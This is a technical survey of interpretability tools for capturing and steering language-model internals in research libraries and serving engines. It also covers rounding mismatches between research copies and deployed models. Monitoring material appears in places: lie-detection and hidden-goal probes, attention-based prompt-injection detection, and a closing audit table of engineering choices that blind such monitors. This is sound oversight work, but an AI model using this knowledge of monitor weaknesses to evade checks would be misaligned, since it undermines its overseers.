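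For reading a model's internals without changing them, TorchLens (Taylor and Kriegeskorte, 2023) goes further by recording the result of every operation in a forward pass, including operations outside any module. This is convenient for finding out what an unfamiliar model computes, but storing every result quickly becomes impractical for a large language model.

### Patching the source code

Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind work with model code that other teams own and keep changing. In a progress update, Conmy, Nanda and their colleagues describe their options for inspecting a model's internal values. Asking the code's owners to tag every value of interest takes some persuasion, and a separate copy of the code soon goes out of date. They settled on a set of small patches that a program applies when it imports the model code.

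Each patch pairs a fragment of the original source with a replacement. For example, a patch might target the line that adds the MLP's output to the residual stream and insert a call that tags the output before it is added. The program matches the code's parsed structure rather than its text, so patches still work after changes to spacing or comments, but they break if a variable in the matched fragment is renamed.

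Google DeepMind's *Mishax* is the published version. Its second component turns a forward pass into an ordinary Python loop. Each iteration receives one tagged value, which the researcher can save or replace before the model continues. Because Mishax can reach any value that the source code names, it is the strongest choice for code that somebody else maintains. Its developers advise using its patches sparingly because the patches bypass the usual boundaries between pieces of software.

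The same update describes an obstacle specific to compiled JAX code. A model's layers are nearly identical, so developers often write them as one loop, called a `scan`, which JAX can compile much faster than dozens of separate layers. A researcher who tags the MLP activations in the loop body gets them for every layer, and the compiler at the time could not discard the ones she didn't want. For a model the size of Qwen3-8B and eight prompts of 4,096 tokens, one layer's activations take 0.8 GB and all 36 layers' take 29 GB. The team solved this by carrying a storage array through the loop and writing to it only at the chosen layer. In preliminary tests on models such as Pythia 12B, this approach compiled several times faster than writing out every layer and ran at about the same speed.

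### A model as an editable data structure

Penzai, another JAX library from Google DeepMind, does without hooks. Johnson (2024), in *Penzai + Treescope*, builds the whole forward pass from small parts that the user can see and rearrange. Softmax is a part of its own, so a researcher can insert something directly after it:

```python
softmaxes = pz.select(model).at_instances_of(pz.nn.Softmax)
edited = softmaxes.insert_after(my_layer)
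```

`my_layer` then receives every attention pattern and can save or change it. The original `model` is unchanged, so no forgotten hook can carry over into the next experiment. The researcher can also make edits that are awkward with hooks, such as replacing an MLP with a linear approximation of it. Penzai is probably the cleanest of these tools for experiments that restructure a model.

Someone has to rebuild each architecture from Penzai's parts, a drawback it shares with the early TransformerLens. In 2024 Penzai supported Gemma, Llama 1 to 3, Mistral 7B and Pythia.

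| Tool | Values within reach | Work for a new architecture | Whose code runs | Gradients | Remote use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hooks | Inputs and outputs of modules | Look up names and return types | The developer's | Yes | No |
| HookedTransformer | All named points, including attention scores | Reimplement it | TransformerLens's own | Yes | No |
| TransformerBridge | Standard points that the adapter maps | Write an adapter | The developer's | Yes | Not built in |
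| NNsight | Module inputs and outputs, and calls inside `forward()` | Look up names and return types | The developer's | Yes | Through NDIF |
| nnterp | As NNsight, with standard names for the main ones | Often none, otherwise a list of names | The developer's | Through NNsight | Planned in 2025 |
| graphpatch | Any operation in the extracted graph | None if extraction works | A graph of the developer's code | Probably | No |
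| Mishax | Anything the source code names | Write patches | The developer's, with patches | Yes, through JAX | No |
| Penzai | Anything between two parts | Rebuild it from Penzai's parts | Penzai's own | Yes, through JAX | No |

Running the developer's code does not guarantee the deployed model's exact numbers, which also depend on kernels and number formats.

### Garcon: access built into a laboratory's own code

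A laboratory can build support for inspection into its own model code from the start. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest public account of a laboratory doing this. Researchers at Anthropic wanted to use notebooks and hooks on models too large for one machine, so they built a server that loads the model and accepts experiments.

A researcher starts a Garcon server by giving it a name and the path to a saved model. Garcon determines the configuration and the number of GPUs. The researcher then connects from a notebook with `garcon.connect("my-garcon")`. Several people can share a server. Servers launched from a notebook shut down after an hour without use.

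Garcon's hook points are called *probe points*, and each has a name such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`. To use one, the researcher writes a function that takes a storage object and the tensor at that point. If the function returns a tensor, it replaces the original, as with a PyTorch hook. Garcon sends the function to the server, where there is one process per GPU and all the processes run the same request in step. The server gathers the pieces of a tensor that sit on different GPUs, so the researcher doesn't have to know how the model is split. The interface also covers gradients and weights.

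The storage object lasts from one run to the next, so large experiments can accumulate results on the server. For example, to find the text that activates each neuron most, a function can keep a running list of each neuron's ten highest activations while millions of examples pass through. In a model with Qwen3-8B's dimensions, storing ten 32-bit values for each of its 442,368 neurons takes 18 MB in total, while sending every neuron's activation back to the notebook would take 885 KB per token.

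All this took only about 1,000 lines of code, but the code relied on Anthropic's existing software for distributed models. The set of probe points varied with the architecture. Elhage and colleagues describe the implementation as closely tied to their model code, so another laboratory could copy the design more easily than the program. Anthropic's interpretability team came to use the tool for nearly all its work, even on small models, partly because researchers didn't have to wait for a model to load if a server was already running.

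Later accounts of laboratories' internal tools are less detailed. According to InfoQ (2024), OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, released in 2024, includes a server that runs the model and a simple GPT-2 library with built-in hooks. It shows the same preference for code written for inspection, but only for small models. By August 2026, Anthropic was recruiting engineers for a new infrastructure effort within its interpretability team. The effort was meant to give researchers access to frontier models that is "secure by default, private by design" and still easy to use, whereas the 2021 description of Garcon hardly discusses security.

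## Tools that read from serving engines

A serving engine can run an experiment much faster than research code. In *vLLM.hook*, a talk about IBM's plug-in for vLLM, Ko and Chen (2026) timed activation steering on Phi-3-mini at 25.1 seconds in Hugging Face Transformers and 2.7 seconds in vLLM. Researchers who study very large models often need that speed, and anyone who monitors live traffic has to work inside the engine. Several tools now work inside the engine and handle batching, caching and multiple GPUs for the user, but most give access to far fewer values than the research libraries do.

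### Hidden states through a dummy draft model

vLLM's built-in hidden-state extraction reuses code written for speculative decoding. Draft models such as EAGLE-3 make better guesses when they can read the large model's residual stream at several layers, so vLLM already had code to collect those vectors. It also had *KV connectors*, which send cached keys and values to disk or to another machine. Schmitt-Ulms explains how the extraction feature combines the two:

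1. The user starts the engine with a dummy draft model and a list of layers.
2. During the forward pass, vLLM gives the dummy model the residual stream at those layers, as it would for a real draft model.
3. The dummy model's only attention layer computes no attention. It writes the vectors into its own KV cache.
4. A KV connector saves that cache to a file, and the engine's response includes the file's path.

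The layer numbers count completed layers. For Qwen3-8B, 20 gives the residual stream after layer 20, and 36 gives it after the last layer but before the final normalization. vLLM adds the two tensors that each layer returns, so the user gets the true residual stream.

Storing the outputs of four layers of Qwen3-8B adds 33 KB per token to the 147 KB that the KV cache already uses. Storing the input and the outputs of all 36 layers cuts the number of tokens that fit in the same memory to about a third. The dummy model also takes the setting that a real draft model would use, so the engine can't use speculative decoding at the same time.

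The first version of vLLM's hidden-state extraction covered only the prompt. To get hidden states for an answer too, a researcher could generate the answer, then submit the prompt and answer together as a new prompt, with output limited to one token. vLLM's *Extract Hidden States* documents a newer option that saves the output tokens' hidden states directly.

The first version also made the engine wait while it wrote each file. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, eight background threads now write the files by default. Users still have to turn off chunked prefill, although Schmitt-Ulms lists it as a feature the design supports. Hidden state extraction doesn't give users access to other internals or let them change any values.

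### What SGLang offers

SGLang could return hidden states by May 2025, well before vLLM. A server started with `--enable-return-hidden-states` includes the last layer's vectors in its ordinary response. The early version had trouble with caching and batching. In the discussion of SGLang's *fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect* (2025), a user reported sending the same prompt to QwQ-32B several times and getting only one vector for the whole prompt on the repeats, because the engine had cached the other tokens. Another user reported to SGLang that in a batch, the prompts' vectors were attached to one or a few of the requests. The same code worked with a batch of one, so a researcher who tested it on a single prompt would have missed the problem.

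SGLang can also attach forward hooks at launch. The user lists the target modules in a configuration file and names a function that creates the hook. These are ordinary PyTorch hooks, so they don't run when the engine replays a CUDA graph.

SGLang's plug-in system is the most flexible option. A plug-in can run code before or after any function in the engine, or replace the function. Much of what Goodfire added to its copy of SGLang could probably be a plug-in today. A plug-in would be easier to maintain than a separate copy of the engine, but it could still break whenever SGLang's developers rename a function.

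### Plug-ins that use PyTorch hooks

vLLM-Lens, from the UK AI Security Institute, reads and steers the residual stream. Each request carries its own list of layers to capture or vectors to add, so one batch can contain steered, probed and ordinary requests. A hook uses vLLM's record of where each request starts and ends to select the right rows. With tensor parallelism, it captures from one GPU but steers on every GPU. It compresses the captured vectors without loss and keeps them in CPU memory until the request finishes. The scheduler sometimes runs a little past the end of an answer, so vLLM-Lens removes the extra rows before returning the rest.

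vLLM-Lens supports tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism across several machines because its developers wanted to study models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Some behaviours they cared about, such as awareness of being evaluated, had appeared in those models but not in smaller ones. In one test, they ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations. This took just under two minutes for Gemma 3 27B on 2 GPUs, and four and a half minutes for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on 16. vLLM-Lens is a good choice for probing or steering very large open models if the researcher needs only the residual stream.

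IBM's vLLM Hook was designed mainly for monitoring and can also read attention. *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, 2026) gives the example of detecting prompt injection, where text in a document or message tries to override the operator's instructions. A configuration file lists 41 attention heads in IBM's Granite 3.1 8B model. Hooks on the attention modules save the last token's query and all the keys. A separate program rebuilds that token's attention weights, then calculates the share of attention that goes to the operator's instructions rather than the user's text. A low share suggests an injection. In another mode, vLLM Hook adds a steering vector at a chosen layer.

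Version 0 relied on PyTorch hooks and lost CUDA graph replay, but version 1 keeps it by default.

NNsight's vLLM backend lets researchers write the same `trace` blocks as in the ordinary library, which makes it the most convenient option for moving an existing NNsight experiment to a faster engine. When vLLM-Lens's developers compared it with their own tool, it worked with only one vLLM release and did not support pipeline parallelism.

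### Tools that work inside recorded graphs

DMI-Lib puts its capture operators into the CUDA graph and sends the values to the CPU through a ring buffer. In a comparison on Qwen3-4B, ProjectDMX counted about 438 captures per forward pass, against 37 hidden-state tensors from vLLM's built-in feature. The captures covered both prefill and decode. DMI-Lib suits researchers who want to record many internals, but it can't change any of them.

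*OrigaMI* also runs inside the graph and supports interventions. Its developers surveyed 20 interpretability methods and found that eight hook locations per layer were enough for all of them. A user describes a method in a few lines of Python, and a compiler inserts the method into vLLM's code before the engine records its graphs.

In one of their examples, the model refuses only certain requests. A kernel at layer 12 compares the residual stream with a "condition" vector and writes the result for each token to a small area of GPU memory. Kernels at layers 15 to 23 read that result and add a refusal vector to the tokens that matched. The whole decision happens on the GPU, so it doesn't interrupt the replay.

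OrigaMI can also switch a method off without restarting the engine, by disabling its kernels in the recorded graph. This takes microseconds, while a restart took 28 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and a minute for larger models. An operator could therefore keep a compute-heavy monitor loaded and turn it on only when needed. In a test with Llama 3.1 70B, five sparse autoencoders took up 11.5 GB on each GPU. Turning off their kernels raised the rate of completed requests by 12%, and giving their memory back to the KV cache raised it by another 20%.

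OrigaMI doesn't yet let requests that share a cached prefix use different methods. To support a new model architecture, someone also has to place the hook locations by hand.

The interp-engine library runs Neuronpedia's public tools and uses vLLM by default. Its 34 hook points allow reading and writing, so it is probably the best choice for experiments that need more than the residual stream and must work across architectures. Lin reports checking its results on more than 50 models against Transformers and other interpretability engines, and finding errors in some of the other engines. Users can also choose a faster vLLM backend that needs more GPU memory.

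TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving engine, has a debug feature that exports tensors from inside a compiled model. It can reach many internals, but Yu and colleagues found that it pauses generation at every step to copy them to the CPU. The feature also works only in that engine, so it is better for debugging a TensorRT-LLM deployment than for building research tools.

| Tool | Values within reach | Can it change them? |
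|---|---|---|
| vLLM's built-in extraction | Residual stream at chosen layers | No |
| SGLang's hidden-state option | Last layer's hidden states | No |
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | Yes |
| vLLM Hook | Hidden states, queries and keys, rebuilt attention weights | Yes, by steering |
| NNsight on vLLM | Inputs and outputs of the engine's modules | Yes |
| DMI-Lib | Most values that PyTorch code can store, but not fused attention patterns | No |
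| OrigaMI | Eight locations per layer, including large attention weights | Yes |
| interp-engine | 34 standard points | Yes |
| TensorRT-LLM's debug outputs | Tensors exported from the compiled model | No |

### What the benchmarks compare

Every benchmark below comes from the developers of one of the tools being compared. The benchmarks also measure different things, so percentages in different rows aren't comparable.

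| Developers | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | OPT-30B, 1,000 completions, residual stream at one layer for every token | 8.1 times as fast as Transformers, 10.6 times NNsight on vLLM, 44.8 times TransformerLens |
| DMI-Lib, offline | Three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters in Transformers, seven captures per layer | 0.4–6.8% overhead, against 34–60% for PyTorch hooks and 54–71% for NNsight |
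| DMI-Lib, online | Three models in vLLM, all layers' hidden states, one request per second | vLLM Hook version 0 took 152–252 ms to produce the first token, against 12–34 ms without capture |
| OrigaMI | Llama 3.1 8B, steering at one layer | 1.2% more time per token, against 154% for NNsight and 443% for TransformerLens |
| vLLM Hook | Phi-3-mini, steering | 2.71 seconds, against 2.67 for plain vLLM and 25.1 for Transformers |
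| interp-engine | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Over 40 times the throughput of Transformers |

Much of the speedup in these comparisons comes from the engine rather than the capture method. vLLM-Lens was about 20% slower than plain vLLM, so plain vLLM was roughly ten times as fast as Transformers in that test. DMI-Lib's overhead of a few percent in the offline test is relative to Transformers, so vLLM with a 20% slowdown would give a researcher faster results. OrigaMI's figure for TransformerLens also partly reflects the difference in engines, because TransformerLens doesn't run on vLLM.

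In the first row, NNsight's vLLM backend was slower than plain Transformers because its overhead outweighed the engine's speed advantage. That test used version 0.6.3, and NNsight's developers were already working on a faster backend. In a provisional test by vLLM-Lens's developers, the new backend matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four, so the factor of 10.6 is out of date. vLLM-Lens's developers also note that they ran the comparison on the cluster where they had tuned their own tool.

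The poor result for vLLM Hook is also out of date, since version 1 no longer has to run without CUDA graphs. Even with version 0, IBM measured a much smaller slowdown in its own test. Using vLLM Hook to detect prompt injection raised the running time from 1.060 to 1.072 seconds, about 1%, while a second call to the language model for the same purpose raised it by 9%. IBM's test needed queries and keys from a limited set of heads, whereas Yu and colleagues collected the hidden states of every layer and had each hook copy them to the CPU before the model could continue. The 1% may also come from comparing two runs in eager mode, because losing CUDA graphs would usually add more than that by itself.

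In the same online test, DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per token at up to 16 requests per second. With debug outputs enabled, TensorRT-LLM took 9.3 milliseconds per token on Qwen3-4B, compared with 4.5 milliseconds for plain vLLM. Some of that gap may come from differences between the engines rather than from the debug outputs.

Once the captured data exceeds what the link to the CPU can carry, capturing fewer values saves more time than choosing a faster tool. In the overload test by Yu and colleagues, with all 325 hook points active, DMI-Lib's overhead was 575% to 726%, only modestly better than the 807% for PyTorch hooks. With a small set of hook points, DMI-Lib's overhead was 13% to 32%.

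When exporting attention, OrigaMI avoids much of this traffic by keeping only the large weights. With prompts of 16,000 tokens and answers of 2,000 on Llama 3.1 8B, exporting those weights added 4.9% to the time per token, and recomputing attention added 22.7%. Sparse autoencoders take more compute because they add large matrix multiplications. Running one on a single layer added 2.6% to 9.1% to the time per token, depending on the model, and running them on five layers added 13.5% to 42.8%.

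### Draft models and reinforcement learning as reasons for access

Researchers asked for internals well before engines began to provide them. vLLM's issue tracker has requests for hidden states dating back to at least 2024, and a January 2025 proposal there described a "hidden states processor" that would let users run their own code on the model's final hidden states. In June 2025, David Cox of IBM Research pointed out that fast engines didn't support everything researchers could do in PyTorch. He asked colleagues whether their techniques worked on vLLM, which led to vLLM Hook.

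vLLM added hidden-state extraction in version 0.18.0, in 2026, and Schmitt-Ulms gives draft-model training as the motive. A good draft model can make generation two to five times as fast, and training one requires a large dataset of the main model's hidden states. Teams had been collecting them in one of two ways. Some used Transformers, which was slow and gave slightly different values from vLLM's. Others patched vLLM's internals, which meant repairing the patches as the engine changed. Interpretability researchers had the same two choices, but draft-model training offered a direct benefit to the people who run and develop serving engines.

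vLLM's hidden-state feature was designed for training draft models, which works on finished text, so saving only the prompt's hidden states was enough at first. vLLM's developers also wanted to avoid adding overhead for the many users who don't need hidden states, so they reused existing parts instead of building a general capture system. Ko and Chen surveyed more than 600 papers from six AI conferences and found that the feature could support the methods in only 12.23% of them. They put the figure for vLLM Hook at 100%, but they were judging their own tool.

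Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, creates similar demand. Yu and colleagues used captured hidden states to train smaller versions of Qwen3-8B on a commonsense reasoning test. An 18-layer student trained to match both the teacher's hidden states and its outputs scored 55.1%, compared with 52.2% for one trained on the outputs alone. Developers can capture the hidden states once and reuse them to train students of several sizes.

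Serving engines began recording which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses because of reinforcement learning. In this training, a serving engine generates the answers, and separate training code then computes each token's probability and updates the weights. NVIDIA's *Router Replay* explains that the two programs can send the same token to different experts, even if both are correct. The token's probability then differs for a reason unrelated to learning, which in some cases has made training collapse. To prevent the mismatch, the engine records which experts it chose, and the training code uses the same ones.

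SGLang could record expert routing before vLLM could. xhx1022 (2025) contributed the feature to vLLM in *Support recording expert indices for rollout router replay*, crediting SGLang's version and recent reinforcement learning papers. vLLM merged the change in January 2026. *Router Replay (R2/R3)*, a guide for the training library SWIFT, lists vLLM 0.14.0 as the minimum version, so vLLM could record routing four minor versions before it could extract hidden states.

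Users of the first version of vLLM's routed-experts feature reported that responses took up to ten times as long. Copying data to the CPU stalled the GPU, and the feature didn't work across several machines. The developers replaced that version with a GPU buffer that each expert layer writes to, even during CUDA graph replay. The engine copies the buffer to the CPU while the next step runs. vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay* reports a remaining throughput loss of about 2% for prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each.

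The records also help interpretability researchers by showing, without any hooks, which experts processed each token of the prompt and the answer. vLLM stores only the experts' ID numbers, so researchers have to use the layer's input to calculate how strongly the router weighted each expert. The record contains −1 for tokens that came from the prefix cache. The whole record is missing if the engine interrupted the request and resumed it later.

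Routing records were easier to support because they are small. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers and uses eight experts in each, so the record takes 768 bytes per token, while the residual stream at the input and after every layer takes about 200 KB. Supporting the records still required kernel changes, because some of the expert kernels that vLLM uses choose the experts inside a fused operation. FlashInfer's developers, who supply those kernels, added an output so that the kernel writes its choices to main memory.

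There has been less commercial demand for attention patterns. With vLLM's usual fused kernels, a researcher who wants attention weights still has to recompute them from queries and keys or install a modified kernel such as OrigaMI's.

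## Whether the research copy matches the deployed model

Researchers who can't read a value inside a serving engine usually run the same weights in Transformers or a research library and read it there. The internals of this second implementation rarely match the deployed model's bit for bit. Most differences are small rounding errors, but in a mixture-of-experts model a small error can send a token to a different expert.

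### Why the same weights give different numbers

The bfloat16 format keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256, because the exact sum, 257, is halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256.

Rounding after each addition makes the order of additions matter. Adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, because each 1 is rounded away. Adding the two 1s first gives 258. A program that adds in 32 bits and rounds once at the end also gets 258.

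GPUs usually add up the products of a matrix multiplication in 32 bits, where rounding errors are far smaller than in bfloat16. But they round the total to bfloat16 when they store it, and that can magnify a difference. If two kernels add the same products in different orders and get 256.99997 and 257.00003, the first stores 256 and the second stores 258. Most totals that close together round to the same number, so after one operation two implementations agree on most entries and differ by one bfloat16 step on the rest. Later layers then work from slightly different inputs.

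The order of addition depends on the kernel. GeometricAGI (2026) replaced only the normalization kernel in Qwen3-0.6B with a version from another library. This changed the hidden states, the output probabilities, and the model's score on part of the MMLU-Pro exam.

The numbers a researcher reads also depend on the batch size. When there are only a few rows to process, a matrix library may split one long sum among several of the GPU's processors to keep them busy, then add the partial sums. With many rows, each processor can do whole sums. vLLM also applies some of its fusions only at certain token counts. Other users' requests can therefore change the numbers, even though the GPU normally gives the same result each time it runs the same batch through the same kernels.

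Kernels also differ in where they round. *Sol-H3* (2026), which describes fused kernels for the MiniMax-H3 model, reports that fusions that only rearrange data are bit-identical to the original code, while fusions that do arithmetic may not be. *Is Flash Attention Stable?* (2024) compared FlashAttention and basic attention against a 64-bit calculation on random inputs. In bfloat16, FlashAttention's largest error was about ten times that of basic attention. A researcher who switches to basic attention to see the attention patterns therefore also changes the head outputs slightly.

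More precision doesn't necessarily bring two implementations closer together. *MoE Numeric Parity* (2026) describes a faster implementation of a mixture-of-experts model that gave different output probabilities from Hugging Face's version. Hugging Face's code rounds each expert's contribution to bfloat16 before adding it to the others, while the faster code added them in 32 bits and rounded once. This more accurate sum caused the mismatch. The post measures the gap with $k_3 = r - 1 - \ln r$, averaged over tokens, where $r$ is the ratio of the two implementations' probabilities for a token. The gap was about 0.3 with the 32-bit sum, roughly as if every probability were off by a factor of two. Using Hugging Face's code for the expert layers reduced it to 0.000.

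### Folded and merged weights

Some tools change the weights themselves. As Dumas points out, custom implementations such as TransformerLens's older model class introduce numerical mismatch with the original model. One reason is that TransformerLens can fold a normalization weight $g$ into the matrix that follows:

$$
W(g \odot x) = (W\,\mathrm{diag}(g))\,x .
$$

The two sides are equal in exact arithmetic but can differ in bfloat16, because the left side rounds after multiplying $x$ by $g$, while the right side rounds the new matrix once, on loading. If $g$ has an entry of 1.5 and the matching entry of $W$ is 129/128, their product is 193.5/128, which bfloat16 rounds to 194/128.

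Merging has a similar effect on fine-tuned models. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to each matrix. Operators often merge the correction into the weights so that the model needs fewer multiplications. But a bfloat16 weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so rounding removes a correction of 0.00005. *Sol-H3* keeps the weights and the correction separate for this reason, and fuses the addition of their outputs into the next kernel. A researcher who studies a fine-tuned model should check whether the deployed copy uses merged weights.

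### How a rounding error changes the choice of expert

A mixture-of-experts router picks the experts with the highest scores, so a tiny change in a score near the cutoff can replace one expert with another. Suppose a router picks only one expert. Expert A's score is $x/100$, where $x$ is the sum from the first example, and expert B's score is 2.57.

| | $x$ | Score of A | Score of B | Expert that runs |
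|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding from left to right | 256 | 2.56 | 2.57 | B |
| Adding the 1s first | 258 | 2.58 | 2.57 | A |

The score changed by less than 1%, but the layer's output now comes from a different set of weights.

Real routers usually pick several experts, which limits the effect of rounding. Rounding mostly changes which expert ranks last among those chosen, and that expert has the smallest weight. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weights of the eight chosen experts sum to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/8. Mixtral, an older model from Mistral AI, picks two experts out of eight, so swapping the lower-ranked one can replace up to half of the layer's output.

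TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that, in half precision, the absolute error of Mixtral's logits compared with the default model had a standard deviation of about 0.002. An error of that size changes a token's odds by only 0.2%. But a standard deviation over all the logits is a poor measure of the error on the few tokens where the router chose a different expert, and those are the tokens that matter for a claim about routing. TransformerLens recommends leaving the weights unprocessed or running the model at higher precision.

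Errors also build up with depth. Fireworks AI, an inference company, traced a mismatch to a fused kernel that combines the experts' outputs, adds the shared expert's output, sums across GPUs and normalizes the result. Each step has to use the thread layout that suits the whole kernel, which changes how the step adds numbers. The model has 58 mixture-of-experts layers, and a difference in the first layer passes through the routers of the other 57.

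### How large the differences are in practice

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to Qwen3-235B-A22B 1,000 times, with the model always choosing its most likely next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The answers differed because the batch size varied, which changed the order in which the kernels added numbers. When the company switched to kernels that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

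Once the research copy's answer diverges from the deployed model's, their internals are no longer comparable, because later tokens attend to different text. A researcher studying what happened inside the deployed model during a particular conversation can avoid this by saving the conversation's token IDs and running exactly those tokens through the research copy, rather than letting the copy write its own answer, which may differ.

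Routing can differ a lot even on identical tokens. In October 2025, researchers at Peking University and Xiaomi compared a serving engine with training code on Qwen3-30B-A3B. About 10% of routing decisions differed, or about five of the model's 48 layers for the average token, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Replaying the serving engine's recorded expert choices removes this part of the mismatch, both in training and in a research copy.

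Recurrent layers pose an additional problem because they carry rounding errors forward in their state. *The Three Horsemen of Numerical Divergence in Hybrid Models*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, examines OLMo Hybrid 7B, which mixes attention with recurrent layers. Keeping both the recurrent states and the final logit calculation in 32 bits removed about 40% of the divergence between training and inference measured after 1,000 tokens. Either change alone removed 23% to 25%. The post's author planned to examine kernel fusion and vLLM's kernels next.

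Schmitt-Ulms warns that small mismatches between the hidden states from Transformers and vLLM create a class of potential bugs in training draft models, but doesn't say how large the mismatches are. They matter because the draft model learns from one program's vectors and then has to work with the other's. The same is true of a probe trained in Transformers and deployed in vLLM.

### When capturing a value changes the output

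A capture can itself be a source of mismatch, as Yu and colleagues found with queries and keys in Qwen3-0.6B. Their full results show which hooks leave vLLM's output identical to the last bit:

| What the hook captures | Output in bfloat16 | Output in 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Token IDs | Identical | Identical |
| Queries and keys | Changed | Identical |
| Values, head outputs, attention block's output | Identical | Identical |
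| Attention scores and patterns | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| MLP's input, neurons and output | Identical | Identical |
| Final normalization and logits | Identical | Identical |

Queries and keys are the exception probably because Qwen3 normalizes and then rotates them. The compiler can fuse these two steps and keep the intermediate result in 32 bits. A hook between the steps forces the program to store that result in bfloat16, which would round 1.005 to 1.0078, and the rotation then starts from the rounded number. Values are neither normalized nor rotated, so a hook on them doesn't interrupt any such fusion.

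The captured queries are the ones the observed run used, but they differ slightly from those the model would have used without the hook. This hardly matters for a monitor that runs on every request, since the observed run is the deployed one. It matters more for a researcher who captures queries once and treats them as a record of ordinary operation.

The table covers one small model without mixture-of-experts layers, and a compiler may fuse different steps in another model. Researchers can check a particular hook in a few minutes by running the same batch with and without it and comparing the logits bit for bit. This test won't catch every effect on a busy server, because capture buffers take memory from the KV cache, so the engine may fit fewer requests into a batch and choose different kernels.

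### Which conclusions depend on small differences

Small differences between the research copy and the deployed model can change a linear probe's classification only when its score is close to the threshold. The probe's score is $w \cdot x + b$, so if the deployed activation differs from the research copy's by $\delta$, the score changes by $w \cdot \delta$, which can't exceed $\|w\|\,\|\delta\|$. Suppose the activation has 4,096 dimensions and length 100, the two copies differ by 0.5%, and $w$ has length 1. The score can then change by at most 0.5, and if $\delta$ points in a random direction, the typical change is about 1/64 of that, or 0.008. A conversation that scores 8 above the threshold will stay above it, but one that scores 0.005 above could fall below.

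This reasoning covers rounding errors but not a systematic shift, which can move every score in the same direction. Quantization or a bug can cause such a shift.

A claim about a single token, such as "expert 17 processed this token", is much less reliable. It may be true in the research copy and false in the deployed model, and the researcher can't tell from the research copy's choice alone. She can check the gap between the score of the lowest-ranked chosen expert and that of the next expert below it. If that gap is many times larger than the usual difference between the two copies' scores, the claim probably holds. A claim about many tokens, such as "expert 17 gets most of the Python code", is safer because tokens that switch to the expert tend to offset those that switch away from it.

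Claims about single attention heads fall somewhere in between. Attention has no cutoff, so a small change in a score causes only a small change in the weight. A head that puts 90% of its attention on one name will do so in any correct implementation. But if a head splits its attention almost evenly between two names, the kernel may affect which one gets more. Small causal effects need the same care. If the two copies' logits differ by about 0.002 on a prompt, and switching off a head lowers the right answer's logit by 2 on that prompt, the result safely applies to the deployed model, but a drop of 0.003 would be very weak evidence about it.

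### Tests for a mismatch

A researcher can measure how much the deployed engine's own activations vary by running the same tokens through it alone and in a full batch, then comparing the residual streams at every layer. This variation is a useful baseline because the research copy can't be expected to match the engine more closely than the engine's own runs match each other.

She then runs those tokens through both copies. Feeding a model a fixed text, instead of the tokens it generates, is called *teacher forcing*. The AWS Neuron documentation, which covers moving models to Amazon's AI chips, includes this step near the end of an eight-stage procedure. The procedure starts by matching up the components of the two versions, followed by a quick check of the generated tokens and a separate test of each component to find which ones diverge. The comparison under teacher forcing uses cosine similarity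 and the KL divergence between the output distributions, among other measures.

Cosine similarity can be misleading when comparing residual streams, because on some tokens one coordinate is thousands of times larger than the rest. Suppose that coordinate is 3,000 in both copies, while the other 4,095 coordinates form a vector of length 64 in each copy, and these two vectors are orthogonal. The cosine similarity would still be 0.9995. It's better to divide each coordinate by its typical size before comparing, or to look at the largest errors.

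To tell whether a mismatch comes from rounding or a bug, a researcher can repeat the test in 32 bits. Rounding errors should shrink by a factor of tens of thousands, since the format keeps 16 more binary digits, but an error from reading the wrong layer or leaving out a scale factor won't. However, FlashAttention kernels generally don't accept 32-bit inputs, so the engine has to use a different attention kernel, and the 32-bit test doesn't check the FlashAttention one.

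*Loopback Transformer* (2026) shows how to test a kernel in bfloat16. Its developers compared a fused kernel with plain PyTorch code. In 32 bits, the two agreed to within one part in a million. For bfloat16, the developers calculated the right answer in 64 bits from the same rounded inputs, and checked that the fused kernel's error was no larger than the plain code's. This is a good test of whether a kernel is correct, but it doesn't establish that a research copy matches the deployed model, because two equally accurate kernels can still send the same token to different experts.

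Comparing several tools can catch errors that a single tool's own tests miss. nnterp's load-time tests, for instance, check one model's shapes and interventions but not its agreement with a serving engine. Lin helped fix the errors that interp-engine's validation found in other engines, but doesn't say which engines or how large the errors were, so users of those engines can't tell whether their old results were affected. Researchers can run the public validation scripts on their own models.

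Operators can remove the effect of batch size. According to *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, vLLM's batch-invariant mode uses matrix kernels that add in a fixed order and makes a single worker compute each query's attention. The same write-up describes a test in which the mode failed on Nvidia's L4 GPUs. Batch-invariant kernels are also slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with them and 26 seconds without. The research copy still has to use the same kernels as the engine to get the same numbers, so the simplest way to get an exact match is to run a second copy of the engine.

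## What audits need, and which access laboratories should preserve

A second copy of the serving engine reproduces the deployed model's values, but an auditor can still read only those that the engine's code exposes. The table pairs common audit and monitoring methods with the internals they need. The last column, inferred from how current engines work, lists the engineering choice most likely to interfere.

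| Method | Internals it needs | Likeliest obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse probe on prompts | Residual stream at one or more layers, for every prompt token | Prefix caching, which skips cached tokens |
| Misuse probe on answers | The same, for every new token | Full CUDA graphs, which never call a hook |
| Probe for lies or hidden goals | Residual stream at chosen layers | Layers that return only part of the stream, or change their return type |
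| Prompt-injection detection from attention | Queries and keys of chosen heads | Fused attention kernels |
| Circuit analysis | Attention patterns, head outputs and neurons in every layer | Fused attention kernels |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Residual stream, close to the autoencoder's training data | Low-bit quantization |
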